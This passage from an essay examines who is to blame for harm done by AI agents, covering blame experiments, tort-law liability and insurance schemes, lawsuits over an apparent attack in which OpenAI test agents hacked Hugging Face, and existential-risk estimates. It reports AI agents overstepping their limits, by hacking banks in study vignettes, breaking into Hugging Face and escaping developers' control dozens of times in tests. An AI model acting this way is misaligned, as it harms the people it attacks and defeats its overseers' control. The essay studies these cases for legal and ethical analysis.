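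In the second experiment, with about 160 people, blame depended on who had chosen the crime. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 for blame and the AI 47, a large effect (0.96). When the AI decided to seek power and chose hacking as the method, it got 73 and the user 49. The scores were almost the same when the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose only the method, so participants seem to have cared very little whether the AI was also seeking power.

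People judged humans more harshly for the same behavior. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the final sample, added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. Participants held the developer responsible even though the AI had acted independently, and judged it about equally severely in both versions, so a company that avoids testing to plead ignorance may gain nothing in public opinion. Including the developer hardly changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, most clearly when the user had asked only for money.

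The results also depended on how the story described the machine. In a fifth experiment, with 160 people, the researchers split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money did the same thing as before, but the average blame he received fell from 50 to 28. Fortune (2026) suspects that a similar effect benefits AI companies, because talk of agents "going rogue" or "escaping" makes AI sound independent of the people who built it.

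Carro and Lagnado let people blame everyone as much as they liked. Juries often have to divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, so any fault they assign to the machine leaves less for everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted a business's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent gave some of the fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. Doing so had little to do with seeing AI as having a mind, since the correlations with how much self-control or feeling people attributed to the AI systems they used were only about 0.1.

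The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that had deployed it. Some of this increase is expected, because everyone's share grows when one party is removed. But in 26 of 95 judgements, the user or the victim ended up with more blame than rescaling the original shares would have given them.

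One participant at first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was removed from the case, the participant raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and cut the company's to 30. Under the common rule that reduces damages by the victim's own share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would then receive at most $75,000, which is $15,000 less than if the company had taken on the AI's share.

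## Legal liability when the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

A large AI company could easily pay that victim the full $100,000. But a disaster that harms a whole society could cause more damage than anyone has the money to pay for, and no court could make the creator pay the rest.

Claims of this kind belong to tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them outside any contract. A victim can bring three main kinds of claim against a technology's creator, which differ mostly in how much she has to prove about the creator's conduct.

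### What a victim has to prove

Most American claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused her a loss of a foreseeable kind. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If a precaution costing B would have prevented a loss L that had a probability P, leaving it out is negligent when

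B < P × L.

Courts can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. Likewise, an AI company can't defend loose monitoring of its agents by proving that its competitors were just as lax.

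Proof is harder to get than in a shipping case because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it tested its model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that negligence could also be hard to establish when a model misbehaves in a new way. He warned of "victims without perpetrators" in the article, which The Indian Express reprinted.

Under product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that a product was defective and that the defect injured her. This works well when one bottle explodes and thousands of others from the same factory don't. If she claims the design itself was defective, many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost, which is much like asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

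It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a federal court in October that ChatGPT is not one. OpenAI was responding to three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their claims and that OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in late November. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, so a court might decide that those models were not products even if it treats ChatGPT as one.

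The third kind of claim, strict liability for dangerous activities, began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them, and when the reservoir filled, water ran down the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords still made him pay, because a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage when it does. The Lords limited this rule to unusual uses of land.

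American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The claimant must show that the activity is uncommon, that it creates a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that her injury came from that risk. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category because no safeguard fully removes the danger it poses to computer systems. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, not of stolen data. A developer could also argue that AI is not uncommon, since hundreds of millions of people use it, though very few firms train the most capable models.

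A developer's defense against a negligence claim may strengthen a strict liability claim, and vice versa. If the developer says that ordinary monitoring would have stopped its agents, it admits that it omitted an ordinary precaution, which is negligence. If it says that no reasonable precaution would have stopped them, it describes an activity that stays dangerous however carefully people carry it out, which is much of the test for strict liability.

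*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) warns against imposing strict liability on every kind of AI just to get around problems of fault and foreseeability. That is sensible, since some AI, such as a spelling checker, poses little danger. But the paper also describes an advantage of strict liability for hazardous work. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm its work still causes, however much of the work it does. Strict liability makes the firm pay for that harm too, which gives it a reason to do less of the work.

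### A trillion-dollar harm and a fifty-billion-dollar firm

Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $1 trillion worth of harm, and a court would certainly hold it liable. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the harm. For a probability *p*, a harm *H* and assets *A*,

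expected liability = *p* × min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of harm on average, so the firm is negligent under Hand's formula if it skips the precaution. But under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm only $0.25 billion in expected damages. Under negligence it would save $0.5 billion, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Either way, a firm that cares only about money will not spend the $2 billion.

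Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Japanese law sets no limit on what the operator of a nuclear plant must pay after an accident. But before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, it required TEPCO, the plant's operator, to hold only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times as much. The government provided the money through a special fund and took control of the company.

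Insurance could not fill a gap of this size either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of, which is 2 per cent of the harm in the example. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes. According to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic said in a filing of 10 November that the entire insurance industry might not be able to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident.

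Courts normally award damages only after somebody has been hurt, and no court would exist after extinction. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. If so, ordinary damages give developers the least reason to guard against the disasters that account for most of the expected harm.

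### Compulsory insurance and shared pools

The American nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor and manufacturers were reluctant to build without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under its current version, each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute afterwards, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The Act caps liability at the combined total, about $16 billion, and Congress promises only to consider what more to do. After a serious accident, operators also give up most defences based on fault.

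*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for developers of the most capable AI models. The developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault. With a cap, insurers know the most they could lose, and making one party liable avoids years of litigation over who should pay. A shared pool also gives firms a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

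The usual objection to capping a firm's liability is that it gives the firm less reason to be careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that a firm's solvency limits its liability anyway. That answers the objection only if the cap is at least as high as the firm's assets. In the example, a $20 billion cap would cut expected liability from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion. Exclusive liability can also reduce care, because it excuses investors and business customers who might have insisted on precautions.

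A pool would still pay victims more than a single bankrupt firm could. If ten firms each owed up to $10 billion after an accident, together they could raise up to $100 billion, a tenth of the harm in the example. But a pool could miss some developers, because regulators know where every reactor is but may not know who is running a copied, unregistered model.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure what private companies can't, and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The firm in the example would pay $9.5 billion in advance, which is 1 per cent of the $950 billion it couldn't pay itself. The $2 billion precaution would be worth buying if the government cut the premium to reflect the lower risk. But the government has to estimate the risk correctly. If it put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the whole premium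 would be less than the cost of the precaution.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, while they still have the money. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

Suppose the firm in the example also has a 20 per cent chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, in which an agent does $100 million of damage before somebody stops it. The uncollectible part of the trillion-dollar harm has an expected value of $9.5 billion. Dividing this by 20 per cent gives punitive damages of $47.5 billion for the smaller accident. The firm's expected payments then rise to about $10 billion, in line with the expected harm, and the precaution pays for itself if it halves both chances.

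These figures depend on small accidents being much more common than large ones. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 10 per cent, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the firm doesn't have. With these assets and this harm, the firm can pay the required damages only if the small accident is at least about 19 times as likely as the disaster.

The American constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The punitive award in the example is 475 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* also doubts that courts could find small harms that reliably accompany uninsurable ones, or that developers would learn much from such awards about what to change. A jury in a Hugging Face case would have to estimate how likely the same failure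 was to end in disaster. If one jury chose 1 per cent and another 0.01 per cent, their awards would differ a hundredfold. A rough estimate may still be better than present practice, which in effect treats the risk as zero.

In a reply to a critic, Weil also concedes that his proposal could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The proposal might make companies more eager to hide near misses, so it needs strict rules on reporting them.

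### Lost benefits and free models

These proposals make developers pay for more of the harm without letting them keep more of the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $30 billion in benefits, of which the developer would keep $5 billion, and cause an expected $10 billion in harm. The model is worth building, but a developer who had to pay for all the expected harm would lose $5 billion, so it wouldn't build the model. A government could fix this by paying for the public benefits separately, for example through prizes or research grants. That would be better than exempting the developer from liability, because a developer who doesn't pay for harm has no financial reason to reduce it.

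Liability rules are harder to design for people who give models away. A volunteer who publishes a model for anyone to download earns nothing from it, so she can't buy insurance, and she can't control how others modify it. If she were strictly liable for everything they did with it, only rich companies could afford to publish models. But a dangerous model does as much damage when it is free, and its creator can't recall it. An insurance requirement that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would exempt most volunteers. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's current framework, in which the required insurance increases with those capabilities.

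### Personal and criminal liability

The people who run a company may care more about their own money and freedom than about the company's assets. Florida and Texas have sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026; The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

Executives could not pay for a catastrophe either. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, far more than they had, for failing to protect the Fukushima plant against a tsunami. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one that struck, and criminal courts acquitted three executives on similar grounds.

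A prison sentence doesn't depend on what the defendant can pay. But serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find when an AI agent did something nobody told it to do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for dropping that requirement when developers build agents that put society at risk, as British law does for chemicals that leak into waterways. American law sometimes comes close to this. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a supermarket chain's president was fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to deal with them.

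Imprisoning a man for ten years merely because he was in charge would be far more unjust than fining him $250. Harsh penalties that don't require proof of fault might also drive careful people out of the job and leave it to reckless ones. It would be fairer to make it a crime to knowingly risk a catastrophe, for instance by releasing a model without fixing a specific danger that tests had revealed. Like dangerous driving, this would be an offence even if nobody was hurt, so prosecutors could act before a catastrophe.

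### The law and the lawsuits

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the technology lobby TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents.

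The law still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or entities. So although a developer in a California court can't argue that the agent did it, the developer can still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do it. Of the premises in the case against responsibility, California has rejected premise 1 for machines and left premise 2 open.

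The first suits over the break-ins relied mainly on laws about business practices and computer access. On 29 September 2026, a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack on Hugging Face. The group alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" and asks the court to prohibit further break-ins (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

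A day earlier, Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party had approved. The request, described in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, is part of a case that Florida began in June. That case does include claims for negligence and strict liability, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in late October, mentions no ruling on the request.

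California filed its own case on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman replies in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state has singled the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The tug owners could have made a similar argument, that other tugs also lacked radios.

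The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California courts have applied nuisance law to manufacturers before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled two years later for $305 million.

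IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI entities would owe up to $400,000 in penalties between them. Counting each misleading statement to a customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November.

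Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to Athrappully, the ban would cover systems more capable than each company's best current one. Such an order avoids the problem of the judgment-proof firm, because it takes effect before the harm and doesn't depend on what the defendant can pay. But it would require one judge to weigh the benefits of a whole technology against its dangers, and it would not bind companies not named in the suit.

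The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the whole industry became public on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) notes that such inquiries can take years and that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. At least eight states besides California are also suing the company over chatbots that allegedly harmed children or gave dangerous advice.

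The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Under the directive, a claimant need not prove fault. If a system's technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that the system was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume either once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

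The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI's experimental models were not on the market. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. The directive puts no cap on damages, but that doesn't help the victims of a firm that has run out of money.

### What a judgment shows about blame

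Whether someone has to pay damages does not settle whether they were to blame. Rylands had to pay for a flood that was not his fault. The director whose laboratory leaked a virus on a quiet Sunday owed no damages, even though she had taken the same unjustified risk as the director whose laboratory's leak killed thousands.

A finding of negligence is closer to a moral verdict, because it means that a reasonable person would have acted differently. But courts don't ask whether the defendant was capable of being reasonable. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages, and it caught fire and burned them down. He argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent man. He was to blame as well as liable, because neighbours had warned him for weeks and he had said he would chance it. A less intelligent man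 who didn't understand the warnings would have owed just as much.

Where a catastrophe is possible, the evidence a lawsuit uncovers may be more useful in judging blame than the verdict. In Myrow's report, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that California's case could produce a fuller account of what happened in July. If a manager at OpenAI had read a warning about the monitoring and ignored it to save time, she would be to blame whether or not the court accepted the state's theory of public nuisance. But the public might never find out if the parties settled before trial.

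## Comparing creators with natural hazards, war and autonomous AI

People who study existential risks compare them in advance, usually by putting a probability on each cause. Their lists tend to include natural hazards such as asteroids, nuclear war, engineered diseases, and AI systems that escape human control. None of these probabilities is exact, but even exact ones could not be used to judge whether the creators of dangerous technology are a bigger threat than the causes on the list.

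### Ord's odds

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the odds of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse or tyranny, over the following hundred years. He put natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars at 1 in 10,000 in total. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI at 1 in 10. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, so natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of it.

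Apart from the figure for natural hazards, these numbers are mostly Ord's own well-informed judgement. He says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be even that precise about these risks. It also points out that Ord never says exactly what his figure for AI covers. It might cover only the danger that a system seizes power, or also the danger that a dictator uses an obedient system to make his rule permanent. The difference matters for responsibility, because the dictator's free choice would stand between the developer and the harm. Ord also puts the risk from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen yet at 1 in 30, over thirty times his figure for nuclear war, though there can be no direct evidence for that estimate.

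In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He gave no new figures for any of these risks.

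He lowered his estimate of the climate risk for two reasons. People had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made the world safer. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This second change made nobody safer, because extreme warming had always been less likely than people feared. A change in a risk estimate therefore doesn't always mean that someone deserves credit or blame.

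Ord took some comfort that language models were not inherently agents, though he expected people to turn them into agents. By July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a single test.

### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Ord's figure for natural hazards has much better support than the others. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant yearly rate *μ* of wiping us out, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

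P = e^(−*μt*).

If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had roughly one chance in a million of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 it would have had one chance in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 a century is slightly lower.

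This method doesn't need a complete list of natural hazards, because our ancestors also survived the ones nobody has thought of. The obvious objection is that even if nearly every species like ours died young, the few that lasted long enough to study fossils would still find a long history of survival. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested the effect of this survivorship bias by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of such research. If a species can reach that stage at any moment, the bias at most roughly doubles the limits. Where extinction is very likely, the species that develop science have usually done so early, so they find a short record of survival. The objection succeeds only if a species needs a nearly fixed and very long time to develop science, which the three researchers consider implausible.

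The bound applies only to extinction, not to a permanent collapse. It also assumes that natural dangers have not grown, which is doubtful for diseases now that an infected person can cross the world in a day. Nor does it limit the risk from anything people have invented. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same one-in-ten test, that record rules out only yearly risks above about 2.8 per cent, and a risk of 2.8 per cent a year comes to about 94 per cent over a century.

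### The tournament of 2022

When there is no record to work from, researchers ask people to estimate the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a history of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. From June to October they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

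| | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9% |

AI ranks first as a risk of extinction, but nuclear war ranks first as a risk of killing a tenth of humanity. Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about the risk of nuclear extinction, but their estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300, although Ord was estimating something broader than extinction. They put AI, nuclear and natural risks in the same order but disagree on the ratios between them, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios too. Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear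 war, while the superforecasters think it is about five times as dangerous.

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. AI specialists put the chance of extinction by AI at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

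There are good reasons to distrust both groups. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant dates it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The superforecasters did this better than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another, and they belong to a small circle who often discuss forecasts together. The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has existential risk as a central concern, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

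The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. Members of the public gave the institute estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds and included examples of very rare events than when it asked for a percentage. Wording probably affects experts less, but nobody knows how much less.

Two forecasts about nuclear war suggest that superforecasters have trouble too. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In a later study, a different group gave a 1 per cent chance that they would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The second death toll is about eighty times smaller and should be much more likely, yet the group gave it a lower probability.

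The newest evidence about the tournament's figures comes from comparing its forecasts with what happened. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. This weakens the superforecasters' low figure for AI, since they said in a later survey that they would more than quadruple it if human-level AI arrived by 2070. But it doesn't vindicate the pessimists, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and the most accurate forecasters had no particular view of the long-term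 risks.

AI researchers have answered similar questions in other surveys. In one from late 2023, which had 2,778 respondents, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Musk and Amodei have given higher figures, as have many people who work on AI safety, though people who think AI is harmless are unlikely to go into that field.

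Ranking the hazards introduces another error. Suppose ten hazards each carry a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that all ten estimates are too low is only 1 in 1,024, so the top-ranked hazard will almost certainly be one whose risk was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and it is worst where the evidence is weakest. It is a reason to lower Ord's figure for AI more than his figure for asteroids.

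*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. That is right for fine comparisons, but the numbers can still show that a risk deserves attention. If two estimates might each be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a threefold difference between them is no reason to move money from one hazard to the other. But even the 0.38 per cent that the superforecasters, the sceptics in the tournament, gave for AI would mean about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive.

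### Why creators are not a fourth source of risk

None of these lists has a row for creators, and there is a good reason to leave it out. A nuclear catastrophe requires both weapons and a conflict in which somebody fires them. The risk that Ord puts at 1 in 1,000 would be zero if nobody had built the weapons, and practically zero if no states were hostile to one another. Builders and conflict therefore each seem to account for all of the risk, and giving each a row would bring the total to 200 per cent.

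When causes work together, the shares of the harm due to each can add up to more than 100 per cent, unlike the shares in a company. Phenylketonuria, a rare disease, damages the brains of children who inherit two faulty copies of a gene and eat ordinary amounts of protein. Doctors can prevent the damage with a special diet, and children without the two faulty copies don't need it. So the damage is entirely due to the genes and also entirely due to the diet.

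If we divided the nuclear risk equally among its causes so that the shares added up to 100 per cent, the builders of warheads would seem less responsible merely because we had listed more causes. They would have half the risk if we listed only them and the warring states, a third if we added the missiles or aircraft that a catastrophe on this scale also needs, and a quarter if we added the failure of diplomacy.

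It makes more sense to compare actions than causes. If the risk is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war ends in a nuclear catastrophe, halving either one halves the risk, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. But changing one chance can also change the other. If fear of nuclear weapons has kept the great powers from fighting, getting rid of the weapons would end the nuclear risk but might bring back large conventional wars.

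"Creators" and "war" are answers to different questions about the same event. The table below keeps three such questions apart.

| Hazard | Who originated it | Who or what triggers the harm | Who failed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Nobody | An orbit that crosses the Earth's | Governments that did not search for asteroids or prepare to deflect one |
| Natural pandemic | Nobody | A virus that passes from animals to people | Health agencies and governments that reacted too late |
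| Engineered pandemic | Researchers and their funders | A leak or an attacker | Laboratory managers, review bodies, sellers of DNA |
| Nuclear war | Scientists, arms makers and the governments that paid them | Leaders who order a launch | Governments that let arms control and crisis talks fail |
| Extreme climate change | The people who developed engines and power stations that burn fossil fuels | Everyone who burns the fuel | Governments and fuel companies that knew of the warming and delayed |
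| Loss of control of AI | Developers and investors | The AI system | Developers, operators and legislators |

The first column lists creators for every hazard that people made. War and AI systems that act on their own are only triggers. Blaming a catastrophe on autonomous AI is therefore not an alternative to blaming the developer, who is in the same row. Only natural hazards are a real alternative, since they have no creator.

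The same party can also appear in more than one column of the same row. The American government paid for the atomic bomb, ordered its use and could have forbidden that use. OpenAI filled every human role in its July test. A chemist who helped to make plutonium appears only in the first column. Calling both the chemist and the government "creators" hides that the government had two more chances to prevent the harm.

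Covid-19 shows how much can depend on the first column. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and that people at one laboratory may have caused more than 25 million deaths. A World Health Organization panel leaned towards an animal origin in 2025 but could not rule out a leak. The virus's origin determines whether a few researchers and their funders created the danger or nobody did. It doesn't change how the virus spread or the mistakes governments made in fighting it.

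A technology could cause even an asteroid impact. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a machine able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They thought misuse of the machine might be a greater danger than natural impacts, because impacts large enough to end civilisation are so rare. Nobody has built a machine powerful enough to pose this danger, although in 2022 NASA shifted the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

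### Torres on who would use the weapon

Several parties contribute to every human-made hazard, so anyone classifying these hazards has to choose which contributor to classify them by. Most writers choose the technology. Émile Torres objected to this in *Agential Risks* (2016), arguing that a dangerous tool can end the world only if an agent uses it, through "error or terror". Scholars had described the tools in detail but had hardly studied the agents.

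Torres asks who would press a button that killed everyone. Most terrorists would not, because they want territory, revenge or a change of government, and they need the world to survive to enjoy these. The people who might press it include believers who expect the apocalypse to bring paradise, extremists who think nature would be better off without us, people who conclude that life should end because there is so much suffering in the world, and loners with a grudge against everybody. Torres also counts a superintelligent machine as a possible agent.

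Unlike a list of technologies, this approach shows that the danger depends on rare motives as well as on the technology. If a million people could make a lethal virus and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to release it, the chance that at least one would want to is about 63 per cent. If only ten people could make it, the chance is about one in 100,000.

But it also depends on how many people have the means, and creators largely decide that. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected the apocalypse, had the motive, the money and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve gas. The sect wanted to kill far more, but failed because the weapons were difficult to make. Anybody who makes such weapons easier to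 produce is therefore partly responsible if another group uses them.

### Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe think looking for a culprit can mislead. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they note that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third, structure, for cases where a technology changes everyone's situation.

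They use the railways of 1914 as an illustration. On one account of how the First World War began, the great powers' mobilisation plans depended on tightly interlocking railway timetables. Governments risked being overrun if they waited, and could not easily stop once they had begun to mobilise. The trains ran as their engineers intended, and armies used them for a normal purpose, so there was neither an accident nor misuse. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one nuclear power find another's hidden missiles. The second country might then be more willing to fire early in a crisis, even if the first never meant to attack.

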